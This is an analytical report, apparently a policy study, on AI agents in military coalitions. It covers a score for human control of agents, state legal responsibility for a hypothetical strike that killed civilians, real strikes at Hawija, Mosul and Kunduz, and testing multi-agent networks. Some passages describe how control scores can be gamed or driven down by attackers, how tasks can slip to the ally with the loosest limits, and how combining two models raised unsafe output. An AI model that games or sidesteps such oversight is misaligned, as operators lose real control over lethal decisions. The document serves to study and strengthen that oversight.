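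If governments approve "strikes on confirmed missile batteries" in advance and an agent does the confirming, the agent has in effect made the decision to strike. Advance approval is reasonable for incoming missiles and drones, because radar can measure their speed and course and allied flight plans are available for comparison. For strikes on the ground, it should cover only preparation, such as moving aircraft or collecting more pictures. Each approval should expire on a fixed date, and the red card holder should be able to withdraw it at any time.

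### A running score for control

Advance approval also requires some way to tell when an agent has stopped following its instructions. Sahoo proposes a Control Quality Score, which treats human control as something that rises and falls during a mission. It combines six measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Interpretation:** how closely the agent's understanding of its instructions matches what the operators meant.
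- **Correction:** how much its behaviour changes after an order, compared with the change the operator wanted.
- **Belief:** how close the agent's confidence in key assessments is to the operator's, judged by the largest gap.
- **Irreversibility:** how much remains of a budget for actions that nobody can undo. Reading a database costs nothing, and sending permission to fire costs a full point.
- **Freshness:** how recently the operator and the agent compared their pictures of the situation.
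- **Coherence:** what share of the agents respond and behave consistently.

The overall score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(*n*₁, *n*₂, *n*₃, *n*₄, *n*₅, *n*₆)

Software outside the agents then applies one of five levels.

| Score | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Operators check the agents more often |
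| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Agents may take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Agents protect themselves and need permission for each action |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Agents follow a preset safe behaviour and take no action of their own |

Sahoo illustrates the score with the eight surveillance drones from the earlier example of false sensor data. All the numbers are invented.

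| Minute | Event | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | Three drones accept the false data | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | One drone largely ignores a correction | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | The commander resets that drone's assessments | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | A scheduled check confirms every drone's state | 0.86 | Normal |

At minute 28, the six measures are 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.00. Their average is 0.78, which would have allowed the drones to take irreversible actions. The minimum rule prevents a good result on one measure from hiding a bad one on another, but it also produces false alarms. If each measure gave a falsely low reading 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 26 per cent of the time.

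Sahoo doesn't explain how the score in the example reaches its last figure, 0.86. At minute 33, the lowest measure is the irreversibility budget, at 0.71. That budget only shrinks with use, so the score can't reach 0.86 unless the commander tops it up. Sahoo's rules allow this, so a commander can raise the score without improving control over the drones. The warning levels also need work, because the budget triggers its own alert only when it falls below 0.3. By then the score has already fallen below 0.4, the level at which almost everything stops.

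Sahoo accepts that the measures still have to be calibrated against real systems. A more serious limitation is that the belief measure tracks agreement rather than accuracy. It would be at its maximum if A's officer and A's agent were both wrongly sure that the forestry crew was a missile battery. None of the six measures records whether an officer had the evidence and time to refuse, so the score could stay at 0.92 even if a red card holder approved a strike every 36 seconds.

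### When states set different thresholds

Sahoo wants international standards for the measures used to test agents before deployment, but leaves the pass marks to national procurement agencies. Without such standards, two countries could score the same disagreement between an agent and its operator differently. Suppose the agent's confidence differs from the operator's by 0.3. If country A allows a maximum gap of 0.6, the belief measure is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, and country A restricts its agent. If country B allows a maximum gap of 1, the measure is 0.7, and country B lets its agent continue.

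States could also agree on the measures but not on when to step in. Suppose A restricts its agents when their scores fall below 0.6 and B does so below 0.5, and a jammed sensor lowers both countries' scores to 0.58. A's drone may no longer take irreversible actions, but the plan made by B's agent still depends on the drone completing its task. An orchestrator with orders to keep the mission moving might pass the task to B. Tasks would then move to whichever country had the loosest limits, just when control had weakened. A's refusal would still bind A's drone, but the coalition would go ahead with the action that A's safeguard had stopped.

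Applying the strictest threshold to everyone would prevent this, but one country's faulty sensor could then halt the whole coalition. It would also give an enemy an obvious target. Sahoo warns that attackers may lower the scores to make agents stop working, and suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them within approved limits. But allies who don't know each other's thresholds can't plan for when a partner's agent stops.

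They could share the level instead of the score or the threshold. A's agent would report that it was restricted, and the orchestrator would have to return the unfinished task to an officer, with A's reason if A could release it. The officer could still give the task to B, but B's red card holder would first learn that A's agent had stopped.

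## Which country is legally responsible

If several countries' AI agents handle a task that results in civilian deaths, more than one government will have contributed to those deaths. The rules that determine which of them are legally responsible predate AI agents and apply to states and people, not software. A hypothetical case shows how these rules would apply.

1. State A's intelligence agent reports that fighters are storing rockets in a building. It notes that the latest picture is five weeks old.
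2. An orchestrator at the coalition headquarters merges this with two other reports and leaves out the date.
3. State B's planning agent assigns the strike to state C, and an officer from B signs the order.
4. C's red card holder approves it, and C's aircraft destroys the building.

The fighters had left a month earlier. Two families had moved in, and twelve people die.

### Whether the strike broke the law

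A state is responsible for an act only if the act counts as its own and breaches one of its obligations. Both conditions come from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them.

An attack that kills twelve civilians does not necessarily break the laws of war. Those laws forbid attacks aimed at civilians, and attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. They also require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target. Lawyers judge those decisions by the information reasonably available at the time.

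A Dutch air strike in Mosul, Iraq, killed seven civilians in March 2016. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* reports that the strike relied on American intelligence that was seven weeks old, which was within the coalition's secret time limit. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026) concluded that the building was a legitimate target based on the information available then, but not based on what is known now.

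C could use the same defence. Its success would depend on whether a careful officer would have asked how old the picture was. We assume below that C's officer should have asked, so the strike was unlawful.

### C's pilot, B's planners and their software

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, which include its armed forces. C is therefore responsible for the conduct of its pilot and its red card holder. This would be true even if the pilot had disobeyed orders, because Article 7 covers organs that exceed their authority.

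C could not avoid responsibility by blaming a faulty agent either. Software has no legal standing, so C's responsibility depends on the conduct of the people who chose the agent, set its limits and acted on its output. If a private company ran the agent on C's instructions, the company's conduct would also be attributed to C under Article 8.

B dropped no bombs, but its officers planned the attack, and the duty to check the target applies to planners too. If they let the agent assign the strike without asking for the date, B may have breached its own obligation. A's analysts are also organs of their state, but they only reported a building and neither planned nor decided on an attack, so a claim against A probably needs a different rule.

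### If C had lent its aircraft to B

Suppose the coalition commander is a general from B. C might argue that it had lent B the aircraft, so B alone is responsible for the strike. Article 6 allows this if the lent organ exercises the governmental authority of the borrowing state. According to the commission's commentary, the organ must also act under the borrower's exclusive direction and control. The argument fails because C paid and disciplined its pilot and could refuse the task.

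Countries in real coalitions usually keep the same powers. The Netherlands transferred operational control of its F-16s to the coalition's air commander on 3 October 2014 but kept a red card holder, who could refuse missions on its behalf, according to the Dutch inquiry into the 2015 strike on Hawija (Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija, 2025).

Article 6 would fit better if C sent ten analysts to work inside B's defence ministry, under B's orders and with no veto from C. If A instead gave B a copy of its agent and B's officers ran it, A would have lent equipment rather than a state organ. B would be responsible for how it used the agent, and A could be responsible only for helping B.

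### What A knew

Article 16 makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the helper knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. If C had breached only a treaty that A never joined, A would not be responsible under this rule.

Whether A had the necessary knowledge depends on what happened before it sent the report:

- A's analysts saw the families arrive and sent the report anyway. A knew.
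- Nobody in A had newer information, and neither did its agent. A did not know, however careless the report was.
- A's agent had stored a drone picture from the previous week that showed children outside the building, but it never showed the picture to anyone.

The third possibility is the difficult one. A could argue that a state knows only what its people know. The families' lawyers could reply that A chose to have software read its pictures and should not benefit from that choice. The lawyers' argument is better policy, since a government could otherwise avoid knowledge by automating its analysis. But A has the stronger textual case, because Article 16 requires knowledge and does not cover what a state merely should have known.

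Lawyers also disagree about whether the helper must have meant to facilitate the wrongful act. The commentary requires this intention, but the article itself does not mention it. Under the commentary's reading, A might not be responsible even though the analysts saw the families, if they only wanted to destroy rockets.

A country may also be responsible under the Geneva Conventions, whose members promise to "ensure respect" for the rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads this as a duty to influence partners as well as a country's own troops, but the United States rejects this broad reading.

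### Several states and one bill

If both B and C are responsible for the same wrongful act, Article 47 lets the injured state make a claim against either. If the damage comes to €3 million, the injured state could claim the whole sum from C, but could not then collect another €3 million from B. C could ask B to pay part of it. The article has no formula for the shares, so a coalition that wants one has to agree on it beforehand.

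A claim against A alone could fail on procedural grounds at the International Court of Justice, which hears only states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Under a principle from its 1954 *Monetary Gold* judgment, the court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party. A is responsible under Article 16 only if C acted unlawfully, so C could block the case against A by not accepting the court's jurisdiction.

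These rules mainly govern claims between states, so the families would have to persuade their own government to act, or find a national or human rights court that would hear their case.

### When the headquarters belongs to an organisation

The orchestrator left out the date, so responsibility depends partly on the legal status of the headquarters. A temporary coalition is usually not a legal entity separate from its members. The staff who ran the orchestrator would then remain organs of whichever state employed them, often the state leading the operation.

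NATO is a legal person in its own right. Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011), the conduct of troops whom a state places at an organisation's disposal counts as the organisation's if the organisation exercises "effective control over that conduct". This means controlling the particular act in practice, not just holding formal command.

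Courts have reached different results in such cases.

| Case | What happened | Who had control, according to the court | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Behrami and Saramati*, European Court of Human Rights, 2007 | An unexploded cluster bomb killed a boy in Kosovo, and NATO-led troops detained a man there | The UN Security Council, which kept "ultimate authority and control" | The UN, so the court could not hear the claims |
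| *Al-Jedda*, European Court of Human Rights, 2011 | British troops in Iraq held a man for more than three years without charge | Britain, because the UN had neither effective control nor ultimate authority | Britain |
| *Nuhanović*, Dutch Supreme Court, 2013 | Dutch UN peacekeepers at Srebrenica sent men out of their compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them | The Netherlands, which had effective control over that act | The Netherlands, though the UN could also be responsible |

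Under the *Behrami* approach, C could argue that the strike was attributable to the organisation that authorised the operation. The later judgments make this argument much harder, because C's officer could have stopped the aircraft. The commission's commentary favours operational control over ultimate control, since the body with ultimate control may play no part in the act. *Nuhanović* seems the best guide for a network of agents, because it allows both the headquarters and C to be held responsible for the same strike.

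The test is harder to apply if software performs most of the tasks. C's right to refuse is strong evidence of control, but a red card holder with 36 seconds per strike and no access to A's report has less control in practice. C chose those conditions, which is a good reason to hold it responsible. It would be odd if C could escape responsibility by giving its officer too little time.

The choice between C and NATO matters to the families because they might have no court to go to if the strike counted as NATO's alone. NATO has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights and has immunity from national courts.

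### Individual officers and their commanders

Convicting a person requires more than a breach by a state. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to do so. C's pilot and red card holder believed they were destroying rockets, so neither would normally be guilty. Some other courts have convicted people for reckless attacks. That standard could apply to an officer who kept approving strikes after learning that an agent often misidentified homes.

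A commander can also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Under the court's statute, prosecutors must show that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime
- the commander knew or should have known about it
- the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution.

An AI agent cannot commit the underlying crime because it is not a person who can form criminal intent. If everyone in the chain made an honest mistake, there is no crime for a commander to be responsible for. A commander who knowingly relies on a dangerous agent may still be guilty, but for that decision rather than for the agent's conduct.

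Coalitions make it harder to decide who counts as a subordinate. A general from country B can direct country C's aircraft but usually cannot put C's pilot on trial. International tribunals look at whether a commander had a real ability to prevent or punish crimes. The general could cancel the mission and report the pilot to C, which may be enough to meet that test, but C's own commander is the more obvious defendant.

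### Reviewing weapons under different treaties

States are supposed to find some of these problems before they use a system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires each member to determine whether international law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews weapons under its own policy.

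Each state applies only the rules that bind it, so two allies can review the same system correctly and reach different conclusions. Suppose a planning agent that matches weapons to targets can select cluster munitions. American reviewers could approve the agent, but British reviewers would have to remove that option because Britain, unlike the United States, has joined the treaty banning these weapons.

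The cluster munitions treaty lets its members fight alongside states that use these weapons, but a member may not expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of weapon. If a British AI agent asks the coalition to close a runway and an American officer chooses cluster munitions, Britain has probably not broken this rule. If the agent specifies cluster munitions in a plan for British aircraft, Britain probably has.

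States also differ on which software needs a review. A's intelligence agent doesn't fire weapons, so A might treat it as an office tool. C should be more cautious, because if C regularly bombs what the agent identifies, the agent has become part of C's method of warfare. C would then need A's test results and notice of every major update, which A might consider secret. The orchestrator could go unreviewed if every state assumed that another had reviewed it.

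### Whether AI creates a responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous weapon. In his view, the designers could not predict what the weapon would do, the commander could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

Many lawyers reply that the law already assigns responsibility. Article 4 does not require identifying a guilty person, so C is responsible for the strike whether the mistake began with a pilot, an analyst or a program. In a 2023 article in the *Leiden Journal of International Law*, Bérénice Boutin also traced state responsibility back to the development and purchase of military AI. These lawyers see the gap in the evidence rather than the law, because the families cannot find out what happened inside four separate systems.

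The reply is right about which state an act is attributed to. Sparrow's argument is more persuasive about criminal guilt, but that problem is not new. Honest mistakes with older weapons often ended without a conviction too.

The families would have serious difficulty proving their case, because they would need records from A, the headquarters, B and C to trace the missing date. If they had an independent 70 per cent chance of getting each set, they would have a 24 per cent chance of getting all four. Provenance records could make the facts easier to establish than they were when officers settled such matters by telephone, but only if states keep the records and let an investigator read them.

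Even with perfect records, the families might learn exactly what went wrong and still have no breach to complain of. The records might show that A reported honestly, that B reasonably trusted the headquarters and that C reasonably trusted B. The Dutch finding on Mosul comes close to this result.

Davidovic's 2026 argument about the selection of evidence is a reason to examine A and the headquarters as closely as C. Human Rights Watch has warned about deference to software. If officers come to see such deference as normal, courts may be more willing to call it reasonable. The law can prevent this by requiring more of a state that relies on agents, for example that it ask how old every picture is.

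### Hawija

The Dutch strike on Hawija shows that accountability can be hard even when no AI agent is involved. On the night of 2 June 2015, two F-16s attacked a factory where the Islamic State group (ISIS) made car bombs. The strike set off a large stock of explosives that intelligence services had missed, and this second explosion destroyed much of the surrounding industrial zone. *Committee Sorgdrager*, by the peace organisation PAX, puts civilian deaths at 85 or more, above the official inquiry's minimum of 70.

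The inquiry reopened after missing video turned up. The Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2026) concluded that the Dutch had checked whether strikes were lawful "on the basis of trust" in American intelligence. In October 2014, a Dutch officer in Qatar noted that he had to trust the estimate of civilian harm for another strike because he was not allowed to see it. That month, the Dutch military intelligence service warned the chief of defence and proposed sending more experts. But the government had already fixed the number of troops, and the improvements came only in 2016.

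This dependence was partly a choice. Denmark was also outside the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, but it sent a lawyer and an intelligence officer to the same headquarters from the start. A Danish military expert told the inquiry that when Denmark refused a mission, it was usually because the intelligence officer had found the evidence too weak.

American secrecy also limited what the Dutch could learn afterwards. US Central Command's *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* records that the CIA had linked the site to ISIS through four human sources, but had noted possible harm to the surrounding area. The Dutch, who had dropped the bombs, received a copy with that passage blacked out. The inquiry rejected the claim that the Americans had deliberately withheld a warning, and noted that every agency had accepted the target as legitimate.

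| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2015 | The pilots' report answers "no" on civilian harm for all six weapons, although it mentions damage around the target |
| 25 September 2015 | American investigators finish their report |
| 22 January 2016 | The Dutch receive it |
| About eight months after the strike | The ministry tells Dutch prosecutors about possible civilian deaths |
| October 2019 | Dutch journalists reveal that the Netherlands carried out the strike |
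| November 2022 | The ministry tells the inquiry that video from the morning after no longer exists |
| March 2025 | The ministry announces that the video has turned up at an air base |

The Americans offered to investigate because they had the intelligence, and the Dutch, who lacked it, agreed. That explains why the Dutch waited for the American report, but not the rest of their conduct, because they had their own video showing destroyed homes. The inquiry concluded that the detachment commander should have reported suspected civilian deaths immediately, and that ministry staff had obstructed its fact-finding. Even if a coalition shared all its records, it could therefore still depend on each government's willingness to use them.

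The Dutch defence minister wrote in 2020 that the Netherlands was responsible for the consequences of the Hawija strike but not liable, because the strike was a lawful act of war. Attribution has therefore not been the main obstacle for the victims. The government paid €4.5 million for projects in the town and refused individual compensation. Eleven Iraqis, including Hawija's mayor, have sued the state, according to DutchNews. NL Times reports that in January 2024 a court in The Hague ordered the government to submit more specific records of what it knew before and during the strike.

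In January 2026, the Dutch defence minister apologised in Kirkuk for an error "based on inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026). Apologising for an error in this way admits that the strike was a mistake, but not that it was unlawful.

The Mosul case shows that allies can also disagree about the basic facts. Dutch investigators visited the site, interviewed witnesses and confirmed seven deaths. Just Security reports that US Central Command still calls the allegation "non-credible" for lack of information. It reached that view in 2017 after reviewing a complaint that the Netherlands learned of only in 2023. If a coalition stored such assessments in a shared database, an agent might treat the American entry as settled and leave the deaths out of its next estimate of civilian harm.

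### Kunduz

In 2009, a German colonel in the NATO-led force in Afghanistan ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, and American aircraft carried it out. The dead included two sons of Abdul Hanan. German prosecutors dropped their case against the colonel because he believed only insurgents were present. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Hanan's claim for compensation in October 2016, according to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hanan v. Germany*.

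In January 2016, before that ruling, Hanan had also complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated properly. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate, even though the strike took place abroad during active fighting. One reason was that only Germany could prosecute its troops for serious crimes. But the judges unanimously found the German investigation adequate. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) called that second finding unconvincing.

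The court did not decide whether the strike itself was lawful. Its ruling could still help the families in the invented case if C is a party to the European Convention and has similar exclusive power over its troops. They could demand an investigation without first proving which state caused the error.

Germany could question the officer who gave the order, and he could explain what he had believed and why. C's investigators could question the red card holder, but that person would know only that the report had no date. To learn how the date disappeared, the investigators would need the headquarters' logs and A's original report, and *Hanan* gives C no power to make an ally hand them over.

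## Testing agents that will work together

In the hypothetical strike that killed two families, country C's legal defence depends on whether its officers had good reason to trust the report they received. Test results would be the obvious evidence, but the tests would have to cover A's agent, B's agent and the headquarters orchestrator working together, as they did to produce the report. Tests of the separate agents don't establish how the group behaves.

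### The argument between a test and a claim

Test results are only the evidence in an assurance case, which also needs an argument connecting them to a claim. Suppose B claims that its planning agent never drops an expression of doubt from an ally's report, and its evidence is 300 test reports in which the agent kept every "probably". B must also show why those reports are representative of the ones the agent will receive in an operation. If A's agent writes "assessed with moderate confidence" instead, B's agent may drop the phrase, which would make the claim false even though the test results are sound.

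A programme can therefore complete every required test without establishing how its system will behave in service. To find out why agents make this more likely, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO bodies. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and sorted them into four groups.

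| Group | What testers usually assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can define the range of behaviour, the inputs and the connections in advance |
| Stability | Repeated runs come from one stable process, results stay valid until someone declares a change, and the goal stays fixed |
| Composability | Tests of a separate part remain a reliable guide to how it behaves once combined with others |
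| Supervisability | A person has the awareness, authority and time to step in |

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions. Their review covers only public documents, so secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. They also ran no experiments. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and of test methods, and interviewed about a dozen experts. This evidence is enough to show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it does or how much harm follows.

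### Why a new member makes the certificate out of date

Suppose A, B and C test their agents together in March and receive a certificate that lists every agent, database and link in the network. In June, D connects its cyber agent. Nobody has changed the software of A, B or C, but the orchestrator can now query D's agent and pass on its answers. B's agent may therefore receive kinds of messages that it never received in testing. The number of pairs of national agents that can affect each other has risen from three to six.

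The certificate still accurately describes the March network, but that network no longer exists. According to Richard and colleagues, the old boundary also determined what each state was answerable for, so that is now unclear too. One remedy they discuss is to reopen the assessment of the whole network whenever an agent joins or the structure changes, so testing D's agent alone would not be enough.

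A certificate can also go out of date even when nobody new joins. Armed forces normally retest software after a declared change, such as a new version, but an agent with a memory changes without one. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a naval group's map and passes its memory from one watch to the next. The new officer inherits both what the sensors observed and what the agent inferred, with nothing to distinguish them. The version number is the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Freezing the memory would keep the old test results valid, but it would remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

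The assumption that separately tested parts will work together matters most for a coalition. Engineers usually test each part, then test only the connections between parts. This works when a written specification defines each connection. But agents connect through messages that one agent composes during the operation and another interprets. If country B tests its agent with messages written by its own staff, the results don't show how the agent will handle messages from country A's agent.

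AI models that do well when tested separately can still do badly together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in 2024 that an attacker using either of two language models alone got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time, but an attacker using both got it 43 per cent of the time. The attacker combined the models deliberately, so these figures don't predict how often a coalition network would fail.

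### 72,900 runs

Suppose testers want to show that a network fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5 per cent at 299 runs. Testers therefore need about 300 runs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 per cent. If one run fails, they need about 470 in total.

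Now suppose five states each have three versions of their agent in use, perhaps because ships receive updates later than headquarters. The number of combinations is:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

If five states each have three versions of their agent, there are 243 combinations, and testing each one 300 times takes 72,900 runs. If each run takes ten minutes, a single test network running day and night would need about 506 days. When one state replaces one of its versions, the 81 new combinations require another 24,300 runs. Adding a sixth state with three versions would raise the original total to 218,700.

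Testers could instead spread 300 runs at random over all 243 combinations. If all 300 succeeded, testers would know only that the average failure rate is below 1 per cent. A combination that fails every time would still have a 29 per cent chance of not being tested.

Even 72,900 runs would cover only the situations in the test. Success on the northern road is weak evidence that the agents can evacuate a port. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the network stays the same throughout, which is not true if an agent remembers earlier runs. Testers can wipe its memory before each run, but they would then be testing the agent without the memory it will have in service.

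### Ways to test less than everything

Combination sampling reduces the number of runs by testing every pair of versions rather than every full combination. For five states with three versions each, 11 well-chosen combinations include every pair, which cuts the total to 3,300 runs. But 11 combinations can include at most 110 of the 270 possible trios of versions. The method would therefore miss some faults that need three agents, such as the earlier tank transporter case, where any two plans fit but all three together don't. The method assumes that most faults involve only a few parts, and Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated that assumption for networks of agents.

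Testers can also introduce faults at hand-offs deliberately. For example, they can intercept A's report, delete "probably" and see whether anything stops B's brigade from moving. Cemri and colleagues' list of 14 kinds of failure could serve as a checklist. Testing each kind once at each of the three hand-offs between A and D would take 42 tests. The results would show which hand-offs pass errors on, but not how often those errors arise on their own or what happens with a fault that isn't on the list. A check at each hand-off may also reject a garbled message but accept a well-written false one.

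Replay helps testers find what caused an outcome. Software records every model response, tool result and retrieved document during a run. Testers then repeat the run with the recordings in place of the live systems, change one item and look for the first point where the outcome differs. A replay covers only what was recorded, so if the change leads an agent to ask a new question, there is no recorded answer. Also, A would probably keep its radio intercepts out of a shared recording, so its allies could replay what B did with A's sentence but could not find out why A's agent wrote it.

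Staged fielding starts the network in a small role and expands it as evidence accumulates. The agents might first draft plans that nobody uses, then plans for routine supply, and only later plans for combat. This produces the most realistic evidence, but slowly. A headquarters that makes five plans a day needs 60 days for 300 runs, and some agents may be updated in that time. Two quiet months also provide little evidence of how the agents would cope with an enemy trying to deceive them.

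During each stage, monitors can check for changes in behaviour. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline may miss a slow decline. A safer method is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system, run it on a sample of the same live inputs and compare its outputs with those of the system in service. In a coalition, each state would probably have to run its own frozen copy, because the inputs include that state's secrets.

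### Ten narrower claims

None of these methods supports a general claim that a network of agents is safe. Richard and colleagues therefore propose ten narrower claims, which better methods might eventually support. The examples in this table are invented.

| What testers would try to show | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role and setting | B's agent plans road movements, not air strikes |
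| They can recognise a bad chain of steps behind a good answer | The route is right, but the agent never checked the bridge |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | No order leaves without an officer's approval |
| They can tell a real change from normal variation | The agent chooses the coast road more often than chance explains |
| They can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified | A new flood report caused it, not an old memory |
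| Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | A withdraws a report, and every plan built on it changes |
| They can measure how the group departs from separate test results | B's agent drops "probably" only in reports from A's agent |
| They can observe the messages between agents | Every hand-off leaves a readable record |
| They can trace failures and measure how errors spread | Logs lead from a stranded brigade to the first false report |
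| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group | Agents start approving one another's plans unread |

The claim about rules is probably the easiest to support, because ordinary software outside the agent can enforce many of them. Claims about the group are harder to support. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Testers who haven't measured that variation can't tell whether adding D's agent changed anything.

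The paper makes no claim about whether officers can supervise and control the agents. Testing that requires experiments with people, which the paper leaves to later research.

### One model, different answers

A model can answer the same question differently even when it runs on one server, so allies that use the same model may still get different answers from their agents.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability and normally chooses among them with some randomness. Engineers can turn the randomness off so that the model always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the open model Qwen3-235B still gave 80 distinct answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off. The most common answer appeared only 78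 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause was the server's changing workload. The server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round their results. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A tiny rounding difference can change which token is selected when two are almost equally probable, and the model then continues from a different text.

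The engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The fix doesn't guarantee that two countries will get the same answer, because a different chip or software version can still change the result. A's agent might give one answer every time and B's agent another. Most of these differences are as harmless as the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, but a different word can lead an agent to pick a different tool.

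Timing can also make two agents act differently. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, an opinion article from October 2026, describes a hypothetical case of two allied drones with the same approved software. Each must wait for a check before it recommends sharing a sensor track. One drone's computer is overloaded, so it misses the deadline and follows its fallback rule. This does little harm if the rule is to ask an officer, but if the rule is to carry on, the drone recommends sharing an unchecked track.

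The article proposes replaying identical inputs on each ally's equipment while testers vary the workload, power limits and delays. Agents could pass if they worded their answers differently, but not if a late check gave any of them an extra permission. This is a sensible pass mark, since identical answers could all be wrong in the same way, which would be a correlated failure. Each country could also keep its own hardware and rules. The article gives no results from military systems.

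### What NATO tests at CWIX

NATO already brings its members' systems together for testing each year at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise (CWIX). The 2026 exercise took place in Bydgoszcz, Poland, from 8 to 26 June. More than 4,000 people from 46 countries took part, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which leads the event. *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026), by the host, NATO Joint Force Training Centre, reports more than 600 capabilities and 30,000 tests.

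The tests cover data standards, interfaces, software, command systems and procedures. For example, when one country detects an aircraft, its report may have to pass through several national and NATO systems and still appear correctly on the shared map. The NATO corps headquarters in Greece used the exercise to check its systems against Spiral 5, a set of Federated Mission Networking specifications (NRDC-GR, 2026). Some of the systems tested are nearly ready for service and others are experimental (UK Ministry of Defence, *CWIX 2026*, 2026). Engineers are supposed to find faults, fix them and try again, so a failed test is useful.

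NATO Allied Command Transformation's *CWIX25 Delivers Digital Interoperability for NATO & Nations* (2025) reports that the AI system Maven was among those shown at the 2025 exercise. The Hungarian military site defence.hu (2026) lists AI and autonomous systems among the main areas of the 2026 event. But none of these accounts describes national agents assigning tasks to one another or gives error rates for AI.

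The 30,000 tests average about 50 per capability. That may be plenty for a conventional connection, which usually either works or doesn't, but it is far too few to show that one combination of agents fails less than 1 per cent of the time, even if all 50 tests repeated the same task.

NATO has also developed INSPECT, a platform meant to check continuously whether systems meet its software standards. It was close to entering service in June 2025. INSPECT could quickly show that an update had broken a connection, which would help keep part of the evidence current. But it would not reveal that B's agent had started to ignore A's doubts, because the messages could still meet every standard.

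CWIX would be a good place to test groups of agents, since the national systems and the engineers who understand them are already there. Three weeks would be enough to introduce deliberate faults and test a sample of agent combinations, but changes in an agent's memory over months would need monitoring between exercises.

### Whether allies accept one another's results

If five states each ran all 72,900 tests, they would run 364,500 in total. Accepting one another's results would avoid most of that work, but no public NATO rule requires members to accept an ally's AI tests.

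NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which allied leaders endorsed that June, asks members to recognize one another's certification standards faster, but only "on a voluntary basis". It also aims for new products to be tested and integrated within about 12 months. A follow-up from the next July (NATO, 2026) reports that a pilot of shared test ranges is under way, but contains no commitment to accept the results.

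The planned NATO Innovation Badge, which will start with counter-drone systems, is the closest thing to a shared test result. According to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026), it will rate each system from one to ten for uses such as protecting a convoy or a border. Six countries host test ranges, and observers from the other ranges attend each test so that the methods match. The badge is meant to let a government buy a tested system without repeating the whole evaluation. But a NATO official said the badge was "not a certification", so it would not oblige anyone to accept the result. NATO expected a first pilot in September 2026.

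The badge applies to the configuration that the range tested. Significant updates reduce its validity, and members were still negotiating how large an update must be to count as significant. This question would be much harder for AI agents, because an agent's memory can change every day, while a drone jammer generally stays the same until somebody updates it. A high score for B's agent would also not measure how well it works with A's.

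Even with counter-drone equipment, testing continues after systems have been chosen for NATO members to buy. In November 2026, NATO opened a marketplace where members can buy 16 chosen systems without a new tender. According to Anews' *NATO launches counter-drone marketplace to speed up access to defense technologies* (2026), all 16 were already in use in allied countries and Ukraine, yet the alliance set aside €3.1 million for further tests by members and NATO commands. Members may want to try the equipment in their own conditions, so the further tests aren't evidence that they distrust the earlier results.

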